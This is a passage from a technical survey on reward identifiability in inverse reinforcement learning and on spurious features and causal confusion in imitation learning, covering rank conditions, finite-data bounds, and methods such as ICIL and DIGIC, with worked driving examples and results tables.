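Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function v of the state can replace V here. The resulting reward makes the observed policy optimal, and v becomes its value function. Behaviour determines the first term on the right but does not constrain v.

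Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 18 states and 5 actions, the learner must infer 90 numbers from 72.

Replacing one v with another is called potential shaping. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) points out that, for entropy-regularised agents, only these changes to the reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Economists knew of the problem earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to both Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, so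 the ambiguity also arises outside small finite examples.

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road either stays in her lane or switches in each period, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. She switches half the time, whichever lane she is in. She may not care which lane she is in, but the alternative reward in this table predicts exactly the same behaviour.

| Lane and action | Reward if she is indifferent | Alternative reward |
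|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, switch | 0 | −9 |
| Right, stay | 0 | 1 |
| Right, switch | 0 | 10 |

Under the alternative reward, being in the right lane is worth 10 more in the long run than being in the left. From the left lane, switching loses 9 now and gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, so it is as good as staying. From the right lane, staying earns 1 now and 9 later, which equals the 10 she would get for leaving. Watching her for longer would not show which reward she has, because both give every action the same probability.

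### A second demonstrator with different patience

The first driver's behaviour fits both rewards, but a less patient driver with the same reward and γ = 0.5 would behave differently under each. If both drivers are indifferent, the second also switches half the time. Under the alternative reward, the future gain from entering the right lane shrinks from 9 to 5, which no longer offsets the penalty of 9. The second driver would then move from left to right in only 1.8% of periods and leave the right lane in 98.2%.

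Cao and colleagues proved that two demonstrators with the same reward can determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or dynamics differ in the right way. The constant always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour. To see what "the right way" means, suppose that two rewards both fit both demonstrators. The difference between these rewards must then be a shaping term for each demonstrator, so that

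v₁ − γ₁T¹ₐv₁ = v₂ − γ₂T²ₐv₂ for every action a.

Here T¹ₐ is the first demonstrator's transition matrix for action a. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. If the only solutions are constant functions, the two rewards differ by at most a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. The condition uses a matrix with 2n columns, formed by placing I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side for each action a and stacking the results, where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1.

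The condition is simpler if the dynamics are the same and only the discount factors differ. The learner then subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of some reference action and stacks the differences, which must have rank n − 1. With two lanes, the transition matrices are

- stay: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- switch: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)
- stay minus switch: rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

The last row is the negative of the one before it, so the difference has rank 1. With two states, n − 1 is also 1, so any two different discount factors are enough.

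Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35 every time, which is the required 2 × 18 − 1. On a grid of 100 squares, two demonstrators were also enough, whether they differed only in the amount of random movement (0.4 and 0.2) or only in their discount factors. So the condition seems easy to meet in problems without special structure.

Cao and colleagues show that one demonstrator facing a deadline can be enough to identify a reward that stays the same over time, provided that the learner knows the value of each final state. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less to the demonstrator, as it would to a less patient person. If every final state is worth 0, the driver's last choice depends only on the immediate reward. An indifferent driver would still switch half the time, but one with the alternative reward would almost never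 enter the right lane.

### Adding the weather

Suppose the road can also be dry or wet, and the weather stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.8, whatever the driver does. There are now four states, so the difference between the transition matrices needs rank 3. The matrix below shows this difference, again for staying minus switching, with current states as rows and next states as columns.

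| | Left, dry | Right, dry | Left, wet | Right, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left, dry** | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Right, dry** | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Left, wet** | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Right, wet** | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The second row is the negative of the first and the fourth is the negative of the third, so the rank is only 2. Changing the weather probabilities cannot raise it, because both actions lead to dry weather with the same probability. The two "dry" entries in each row therefore always sum to zero, as do the two "wet" entries, which leaves at most two independent columns.

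We still can't tell whether the driver likes rain. If we add 5 to the reward of every wet state, her expected total bonus depends only on future weather. This raises the Q of staying and switching equally, so her behaviour doesn't change. The same is true for a driver with any other discount factor, car or climate.

Rolland and colleagues prove this in general. A state variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the actions or the other variables. If the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant. The theorem holds even if the variable affects everything else in the problem, and even if it behaves differently in each demonstrator's environment. The favourite song from the first section is a special case, since the radio played it at random.

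Many features that engineers suspect of being spurious are exogenous or nearly so, including the weather, the season, the time of day and, for a small investor, market prices. The dashboard brake light is not exogenous, because it responds to the driver's action. Comparing demonstrators may show whether an exogenous feature is a cause of the action, but it cannot show whether people value the feature for its own sake. The theorem therefore rules out a general procedure for sorting all recorded features into valued and spurious ones by comparing enough people.

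Despite the theorem, we can still recover some preferences that involve the weather. With the two discount factors and the persistent weather above, the equations leave only a bonus that depends on the weather alone undetermined, so they show whether the driver dislikes switching lanes in the rain more than in the dry. Similarly, observing a driver with winter tyres can rule out the invented dislike of fast driving on ice. But neither driver's choices can show whether they dislike icy days.

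The hidden part of the reward is also harmless as long as the variable remains exogenous. A learned reward with a false bonus for rain produces the same driving as the true reward. The bonus becomes dangerous if the system gains some control over the variable. For example, a system that used this reward to choose departure times might delay a trip until it rains.

More of the reward can stay hidden when the weather is less predictable. If each period is equally likely to be dry or wet, regardless of the last, every row of the table becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) or its negative, so the rank falls to 1. The two drivers' behaviour would then also fit a reward for liking the right lane in the dry and disliking it equally in the wet. Nobody can act on this preference, because drivers must choose a lane before they know the next period's weather. A third driver from a rainier place would reveal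 it, since the two parts would no longer cancel on average there, but a simple liking for rain would still be hidden.

### Supplying the features in advance

The theorem does not apply if the learner rules out some rewards before looking at the data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known, independent features, as in Abbeel and Ng's formulation, and only the weights are unknown. Rolland and colleagues add columns for these features to their matrix. They show that when no combination of the features gives a constant reward, two demonstrators determine the weights if and only if the expanded matrix has rank 2n + d.

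They tested this on a standard model from corporate finance, in which a firm chooses how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and an exogenous productivity shock, each with 20 possible values, giving 400 states. Two firms face shocks of different volatility (0.02 and 0.04). The features are the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The table compares the results with those for the random problems.

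| Problem | States | Rank needed | Rank found | Reward determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random problems | 18 | 35 | 35 | up to a constant |
| Investment model, any reward allowed | 400 | 799 | 552 | no |
| Investment model, three known features | 400 | 803 | 803 | exactly |

Without the features, the matrix has 800 columns and rank 552, so the solution space has 248 dimensions instead of 1. The theorem on exogenous variables explains why identification must fail here, but a separate bonus for each of the shock's 20 values accounts for only 20 of those dimensions. More ambiguity remains because capital accumulates by the same rule in both firms.

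With the features, identification succeeds because the learner has assumed that productivity matters only through output. If we added a fourth feature that depended only on the shock, we would again be unable to determine its weight. We therefore cannot use the method to test whether an exogenous feature is spurious, because it works only if we have already excluded that feature.

This is reasonable when an accountant or an engineer has good grounds for the list. The grounds are weaker for recordings of ordinary human behaviour. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about. If a missing factor affects choices, the learner may wrongly attribute those choices to the features it has.

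Another restriction requires the reward to depend on the state and not on the action. In the two-lane example without weather, this rules out the alternative reward, and one driver is enough. But it would not rule out a bonus for rain, which depends only on the state.

### Good behaviour without the full reward

A learner may not need the whole reward if it only has to act well in one new environment. Rolland and colleagues say that two demonstrators' environments "generalise" to a third if every reward that fits both demonstrators also produces an optimal policy there. This happens if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third environment would not narrow down the reward further. A learner that knows the third environment's dynamics can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices, without collecting demonstrations there.

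Their main example is a grid with wind. The agent chooses a direction, and the wind then pushes it one more square. With 100 squares and four wind directions, there are 400 states. The wind is exogenous, so no number of demonstrators can identify the reward. Still, each additional demonstrator with a different wind distribution narrowed it down further, up to the fourth, after which more made no difference. The reward recovered from these four was visibly different from the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

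Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. The two-lane example suggests why. A preference that depends on unpredictable weather can cancel out on average in one climate, and each new climate removes some of these cancellations.

The investment model gave a similar result. Observing firms with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was not enough to determine the reward, but every reward that fitted their behaviour predicted optimal behaviour at a volatility of 0.6.

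Two people with different discount factors can also be enough to predict a third with another discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove this when there is some action, such as staying in lane, that can be taken before or after any other action without changing the probabilities of where the agent ends up. They also give a three-state example in which two people are not enough to predict a third, so some condition of this kind is necessary.

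For many engineering purposes, this kind of generalisation is the more sensible goal, because it is achievable in problems where identification is impossible.

### Finite data

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly a learner can go wrong when it has only a finite set of recordings. Their example has two states and two demonstrators who both want to be in state 1. The first demonstrator has no control over the next state, and the second can influence it only through one action in one state, which changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β.

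The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But when β is small, the demonstrators have so little influence over the state that they act almost at random, whatever they want. The opposite of the true reward, which penalises state 1, then explains both demonstrators almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions do control the state, a policy trained on this reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted reward, which can be at most 10.

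So the learner needs to know how much the two environments differ, as well as whether the rank is high enough. Each demonstrator leaves a set of possible shaping terms, and we can picture the two sets as planes that share only the line of constant rewards. If the planes meet at a wide angle, a small error in the data causes only a small error in the reward. If they are almost parallel, a small error in the data can cause a large error in the reward, because a reward can lie close to both planes and still be far from the line.

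Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with the second principal angle θ, which generalises the angle between two planes to more dimensions. If both demonstrators are within ε of optimal for the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). When θ is small, halving it makes this bound about four times as large.

In the experiments, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, and each provided between a thousand and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the recovered reward then transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions swapped.

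The guarantee is very loose. For entropy-regularised demonstrators, the constant includes the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the temperature. If R and τ are both 1 and γ is 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the guarantee gives a sufficient condition for the worst case, so real problems may need far less data.

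Another result shows that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. This supports the common practice of reusing a learned reward after a small change in dynamics, but not after a large one.

A learner that can choose the environments may need fewer demonstrations. In the method of Villin and colleagues, the learner first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly collects a demonstration under the dynamics where the remaining uncertainty matters most for behaviour. After n rounds, the worst loss over these dynamics is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of how many dynamics are available. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For dynamics outside the set, some error may remain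 regardless of how much data the learner collects.

More data from a single demonstrator in a single environment cannot replace this variety. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how accurately one long recording determines a reward. They select, from all the rewards that fit the policy, the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. They then prove that the squared error in estimating this reward shrinks roughly like N^(−2β/(2β + d)) after N steps, where β measures the smoothness of the true Q and d is the dimension of the state. A lower bound shows that no method can achieve a faster rate in general. With β = 1 and d = 6, halving the squared error takes about 16 times as much data.

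As Belomestny and colleagues point out, this procedure selects a representative reward but does not remove the ambiguity. For the driver who switches lanes half the time, the selected reward is zero everywhere. The estimate would converge to zero even if her true reward were the alternative, with its penalty of 9 and gain of 10.

### What the learner has to assume

These results assume that the demonstrators share a reward, that the learner knows the dynamics, and that the demonstrators depart from perfect choice in a known way. The data can sometimes show that these assumptions are not all true. With 18 states and 5 actions, two demonstrators give 90 equations, but only 35 are independent. The observed policies must therefore satisfy 55 further conditions, and demonstrators with different rewards would usually violate some of them.

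The rank test assumes known dynamics, but the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, there are two actions, and the discount factors are at most 0.9, then a value above 1.8ε for the estimated matrix guarantees that the true matrix passes the test. The demonstrators have to know the dynamics too, or choices they make out of ignorance will be treated as preferences.

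Whether experts share a reward depends on how the engineer describes the situation, as well as on what the experts value. Suppose two drivers both lose 1 in a crash. For the first, driving fast on ice leads to a crash 30% of the time, so the expected loss lowers R(s, a) for that action by 0.3. The second has winter tyres and a 2% risk, so R(s, a) is only 0.02 lower. The two drivers mind a crash equally, but their rewards for the same state and action differ, so the theorem does not apply. The engineer can fix this by making the crash a state with its own reward.

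In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general way to decide how much ambiguity matters, which is to compare the rewards that fit a source of data with the rewards that are interchangeable for a given task. If all the rewards that fit are interchangeable, the ambiguity does no harm. Potential shaping is mild by this standard because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged under the original dynamics. Noisy demonstrators can also be more informative than perfect ones, because the frequency of their small mistakes shows how much better the best action is, which someone who always takes that action never reveals. The ambiguity therefore seems less serious than the count of missing numbers suggests, but only if the learner has the right model of the noise.

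**A known form of rationality.** Suppose two drivers both have the alternative reward and discount at 0.9, but the learner believes the second discounts at 0.5. Both drivers switch lanes half the time. The learner's matrix passes the rank test, and a constant reward fits both policies perfectly, so the learner concludes that the drivers don't care which lane they are in. It can't detect this mistake from the data. The rank condition guarantees a unique answer under the learner's assumptions, but that answer can be wrong if the assumptions are false.

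Small departures from the assumed model do not necessarily invalidate the results. Villin and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour both extend their guarantees to imperfect demonstrators, with an extra error that grows with the demonstrators' suboptimality. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy, provided the learner knows which function it is.

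The situation is much worse if the learner knows nothing about how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is then compatible with every policy. For instance, the planner might ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Whatever policy the learner adopts, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the worst loss that any policy could have under any reward.

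Observing more environments resolves the ambiguity of potential shaping, but it may not resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward. Treating human errors as random noise is also risky, because they are often systematic and the learner can mistake them for evidence of what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs what they call normative assumptions about the planner or the reward, such as which choices count as mistakes, and that it cannot get these from observed behaviour alone.

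## Simulated experiments on imitated policies

Researchers can most easily tell whether a learner has avoided a spurious feature when they added the feature themselves. They start with a task that a demonstrator already does well and add something to the recordings that predicts the demonstrator's actions without causing them. They then test the learner in conditions where the added feature no longer predicts those actions. If a learner does worse only when the recordings contain the feature, the researchers know that the feature misled it.

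This design gives clear evidence about whether a method can cope with the planted feature. However, the researchers decide how that feature varies between environments, so success doesn't show that natural spurious features vary between demonstrators in the same helpful way. The researchers also look for the causes of the demonstrator's action, not the features of the demonstrator's reward. The rewards they report are the scores that trained policies earn in the simulator.

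### A cue that reveals the previous action

De Haan and colleagues added such a feature to five tasks: the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, a simulated car that must climb a hill (MountainCar), and a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper). The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. One group of imitators received the ordinary observations, and another also received the demonstrator's previous action. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In the other two tasks it was an extra number, which the researchers replaced with random noise for the first group.

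An imitator can easily come to rely on the previous action as a cue, because demonstrators often repeat their actions. But once the imitator takes over, the previous action is its own, so it can keep repeating a single mistake.

Imitators trained with and without the cue both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The scores of imitators without the cue approached the demonstrators' as the number of demonstrations grew, while imitators with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never did. In Pong, the cue reduced both the held-out error and the game score, so anyone choosing the policy with the lower error would have picked the one that played worse.

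De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving study by Dequan Wang and others, in which nobody deliberately added a cue. The policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's recent path.

| Measure (lower is better) | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
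| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 and 3.38 ± 2.55), so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

### Repair by trial runs or expert queries

To remove the misleading cue, de Haan and colleagues first train one network to act under every hypothesis about which features cause the demonstrator's actions. Each hypothesis marks every feature as a cause or not, so n features give 2ⁿ hypotheses. At each training step, the method picks a hypothesis at random, hides the features it excludes, and trains the network to predict the demonstrator's action from the rest. The network also receives the hypothesis as an input, so it can behave differently under each one.

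The learner then has to find the right hypothesis, which it can do in two ways:

- **Trial runs.** The learner acts under one hypothesis for a whole episode and records the total reward. After each episode, it uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature helps, then favours the hypotheses that look best.
- **Expert queries.** The learner collects situations where the hypotheses disagree most about what to do, asks the demonstrator what to do there, and keeps the hypothesis that best matches the answers.

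In MountainCar and Hopper, both versions found the true causes. Trial runs recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. Expert queries also helped, and led to more reward than DAgger with far fewer questions to the expert. In the games, trial runs raised the scores in Pong and UpNDown to those of comparable imitators that never saw the cue, but expert queries did not work.

The method needs each input to represent one meaningful quantity. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the score after trial runs fell from −137 to −145, and the score after queries from −140 to −165. For the games, they first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to make each number capture a separate aspect of the scene.

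Both repairs use information that recordings do not contain. Trial runs also require a measured reward, which engineers often lack when they turn to imitation.

### Copying without a planted cue

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same shortcut can arise even when no one adds the previous action to the policy's input, because the policy may be able to work it out from two consecutive camera frames. If a driver waits at a red light for 60 frames and then accelerates for 40, a policy that always repeats the previous action makes only one mistake on the recording, but it would never start moving on the road.

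The experiments used six simulated robots, with velocities hidden so that a single observation was incomplete. Imitators that saw the last two observations became more repetitive than their demonstrators. In Hopper, a separate network predicted the next action from the previous nine with a mean squared error of 0.0086 for the demonstrator and 0.0011 for the imitator.

Their remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make this difficult. The second network also receives the current action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. A further penalty limits how much information the features carry. The table gives average rewards for three of the robots.

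| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning from two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| De Haan and colleagues' method, 100 trial runs | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Demonstrator | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The extra observation helped here, although it also made copying possible. Wen and colleagues think the 2019 method did badly because it could not separate these more complex observations into meaningful features. Their method worked better, but they had to specify which feature to suppress, and it did not significantly improve results on images.

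Comparing demonstrators might not expose this natural shortcut. Most drivers brake for many frames at a time, so the link between one action and the next may be similar for all of them. An invariance test could then accept the previous action as a predictor.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes the causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder that influences both what the imitator sees now and what the demonstrator does next. Spencer and colleagues reply that these experiments contain no true confounder, because all the variables are observed. Cloning would recover the demonstrator's policy given unlimited data covering every combination of features and a model flexible enough to represent that policy.

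On their account, limited data or a model that is too restricted causes the imitator's first errors, which then compound. If the error rate per step is ε, the worst-case number of mistakes over T steps grows like T²ε for cloning, compared with Tε for methods such as DAgger. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, T²ε is 10 mistakes and Tε is 0.1.

They also found that plain cloning did well on standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 to the demonstrator's 3,554 in Hopper, and 4,605 to the demonstrator's 4,487 in HalfCheetah. They report reasonable results even from the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, which they repeated with stronger optimisation and different models.

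One of de Haan and colleagues' results fits this account. They also tried GAIL, which trains a policy in the simulator to produce behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's. In Hopper, the planted cue made no significant difference to GAIL, presumably because the policy's training includes the consequences of its own actions. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes.

The two explanations are compatible. A policy that brakes because it braked a moment ago relies on the wrong cause of braking, and it fails when its own actions change what it sees. The explanations differ in practice over the remedy. If the problem is limited data, better coverage should help. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find which situations the imitator reaches, then giving more weight to demonstrations of similar situations. This doesn't require asking the demonstrator anything further, but it works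 only if the demonstrator sometimes visited those situations. If the cue and the true cause always occur together in the recordings, we cannot tell which one matters by collecting more of the same. Spencer and colleagues also agree that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

### Recent robot policies

The problem persists in 2026, though not in every policy. According to *What Matters, When?* (2026), policies that control robots from camera images are vulnerable to spurious correlations, and robustness to visual changes is unresolved even in large pretrained models. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations often hurts robot imitation. One reason is that policies copy the previous action, but they can also pick up other irrelevant patterns in past observations.

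*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) added a spurious feature to a real robot's task. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each type of pull appeared more often with one background colour. All the tests used white, the colour associated with horizontal pulls. One method for selecting demonstrations wrongly attributed failures to the stacked book. Another correctly identified the demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%.

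Evidence on long histories is mixed. For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise. With little data, longer histories reduced success on some tasks. With more data and a suitable network, the reduction was smaller, and on one task it was no longer statistically significant. Most failures of policies with long histories were errors in handling the object rather than in remembering what to do with it. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting followed by covariate shift, but note that nobody has rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

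Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found the opposite fault in recent diffusion policies, which often made too little use of past actions. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones helped. Removing the previous action is therefore not a safe general rule.

A newer paper, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, studies robots that learn while a human operator corrects them. A small module learns the difference between the operator's action and the action proposed by a large pretrained model. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the pretrained model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95.0% with the module. Success fell to 40.0% when the module also received the proposed action as an input.

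The paper calls this causal confusion and proves that no amount of data removes the shortcut. The proof shows that a module with this input can cancel the proposed action, leaving it with the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. A small module with few corrections will do this badly. But the theorem doesn't show that the module would learn the wrong causes with enough data and capacity.

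### Invariant causal imitation learning

All the fixes so far use trial runs, further questions, extra data or prior knowledge of the spurious feature. Bica and colleagues' invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL) uses only recordings from several environments. It is designed to separate the causes of the action from noise. One encoder, shared by all environments, computes a representation s of the causes, which is the policy's only input. Each environment also has its own encoder for the noise, η.

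Training minimises the sum of five terms:

- **Invariance.** A classifier tries to tell from s which environment an observation came from, and the shared encoder learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.
- **Dynamics.** One model predicts the next s from the current s and action, and a separate model for each environment does the same for η. A decoder combines the two predictions into the next observation, and the loss is the squared error.
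- **Independence.** A neural network estimates how much information s and η share, and the encoders learn to reduce it.
- **Imitation.** The policy learns to give the demonstrator's actions high probability, as in behavioural cloning.
- **Energy.** A separate model learns to give familiar observations low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy. The policy then learns to choose actions whose predicted next observation has low energy, which discourages it from drifting away from situations the demonstrator visited.

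A representation that was always zero would satisfy the invariance term perfectly, but a policy using it could not imitate anyone. The dynamics term makes s and η jointly keep the information needed to predict what happens next, and the independence term discourages them from storing the same information.

The invariance term is risky if the causes are distributed differently across environments, as pedestrians were in the two-city example. A representation that recorded pedestrians would help the classifier identify the city, so the term would push the encoder to discard a true cause of braking. This problem could easily arise with demonstrators who live in different places.

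### Control tasks and ventilator decisions

Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on four simulated tasks. In three of them (Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander), they added copies of three state variables. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random number between −1 and 1 at test time. In the fourth task, the game BeamRider, they rotated the training images 10 degrees left or right and tested on upright images.

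Suppose the demonstrator responds to a velocity with strength 1. In the first environment, where the copy equals the velocity, a policy that gives each a weight of 0.5 behaves identically. If the copy's multiplier changes to −0.5, this policy responds with strength 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The second environment, where the multiplier is 2, rules this policy out because its response there would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. In general, the weights a on the velocity and b on the copy must satisfy a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so b must be 0.

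A linear learner could therefore reject the copy by fitting both environments together, without any invariance penalty. A neural network is more flexible. Bica and colleagues also included the environment label in the observations, so a network can, for example, use the label to adjust for the multiplier and then fail on a multiplier that was not in the training data.

ICIL consistently scored higher than the other methods in the test environments, with 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment. In CartPole, removing the invariance term harmed performance most. ICIL also remained robust as the number of planted variables rose from 3 to 12, while plain cloning got worse.

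In the clinical test, the policy had to predict from intensive care records whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. Each of the three environments contained 2,000 patients, with hourly data on 52 measurements such as heart rate and oxygen saturation. Bica and colleagues added 20 spurious variables, which matched the doctor's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment.

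They compared ICIL with four imitation methods, each with and without the invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalty. The four were cloning, RCAL, which favours policies that imply simple rewards, and ValueDICE and EDM, which also take account of the states the demonstrator visits. The table gives the share of test decisions that matched the doctors'.

| Method | Without IRM | With IRM |
|---|---|---|
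| Behavioural cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | not applicable |

The IRM penalty slightly helped cloning and made the other three methods worse. In the simulated tasks, it generally did not improve results and made training less stable. A likely reason is that, in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more environments than nuisance dimensions, and here there were 2 environments and 20 planted variables.

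ICIL's advantage of 7.2 percentage points over cloning is substantial, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from ignoring the planted variables. If these variables were independent of one another given the action, a rule that chose the opposite of their majority would be right in more than 99% of training cases and fewer than 1% of test cases. Cloning's 78.3% therefore suggests that it hardly relied on them, or that they were less informative than independence would imply. A policy trained without the planted variables would help settle the question, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

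The clinical test also measures only agreement with doctors. Predicting that a doctor will ventilate a patient with low oxygen doesn't reveal how the doctor weighs survival against discomfort or the risks of the procedure.

### Spurious features that do not vary

ICIL and IRM both depend on spurious features behaving differently across environments. Chen, Liang and Lin (2024), in *DIGIC*, give a counterexample with three features. X₃ causes the action A. X₁ depends on X₃ but has no effect on A. X₂ takes one fixed value in the first environment and a different fixed value in the second. Everything else has the same distribution in both:

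P(A, X₁, X₃) = P(A | X₃) P(X₁ | X₃) P(X₃).

Comparing the environments exposes X₂, but X₁ looks as stable as the true cause.

In the two-city example, this would happen if pedestrians were equally common in both cities and the road marking matched their presence equally often. A method that keeps every invariant feature would then keep the marking, while ICP would report no causes.

The learner can still use conditional independence to rule out the marking with recordings from either city. When a pedestrian is present, drivers brake 90% of the time with or without a marking. When no pedestrian is present, they brake 10% of the time either way. Once the learner knows whether a pedestrian is present, the marking adds no information about braking, so under the usual assumptions it cannot be a direct cause.

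DIGIC uses this idea to select features from a single environment. It estimates which features remain linked to the action once the others are known. To do this, it inverts a covariance matrix that a neural network has extended to capture non-linear relationships. It then trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator using only the selected features. The method assumes that all the features come before the action. If a dashboard lamp lit up in the same frame as the braking that triggered it, DIGIC would keep the lamp as a feature because the two would remain linked.

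In six control tasks, Chen and colleagues trained policies in one environment and tested them in another. DIGIC generally earned more reward in the new environment than behavioural cloning or the method of de Haan and colleagues. In two tasks, they then trained on several environments and added a spurious feature that behaved the same way in all of them. IRM did no better than behavioural cloning, and combining IRM with DIGIC's feature selection gave the best results.

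DIGIC found the planted features less consistently in the single-environment tests. As in the experiments of Bica and colleagues, these features were scaled copies of real state variables and a label for the environment.

| Task | Scaled copies found | Environment label found |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0 of 1 | yes |
| Acrobot | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Lunar Lander | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Hopper | 1 of 1 | yes |
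| Ant | 1 of 3 | yes |
| Half Cheetah | 4 of 5 | yes |

DIGIC found only 6 of the 16 scaled copies. The label is an easy case because it never changes within a single environment and so cannot predict anything there. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the copies' strong correlation with the true causes. A fixed multiplier creates a more basic problem, because the copy and the original each make the other redundant. If one variable is always exactly twice another, no test of conditional independence can show which one the demonstrator uses.

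This violates faithfulness, DIGIC's key assumption, which holds that the data contain no independences beyond those implied by the causal graph. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that violations require exact coincidences, which have probability zero if the model's parameters are drawn at random. But de Haan and colleagues had already found a violation in MountainCar. They estimated how much information each input carried about the next action, before and after accounting for the previous state and action.

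| Input | Information about the action | After accounting for the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Planted cue | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

After this adjustment, all three inputs looked almost irrelevant, including the two true causes. The simulator computes the car's current position and velocity exactly from the previous step, so they add no new information. Many real scenes have similarly predictable parts, such as the frame of a car or a goal that stays fixed during a task. De Haan and colleagues concluded that the learner has to intervene in such cases, for example by changing one input while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the demonstrator acts differently.

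## Simulated experiments on learned rewards

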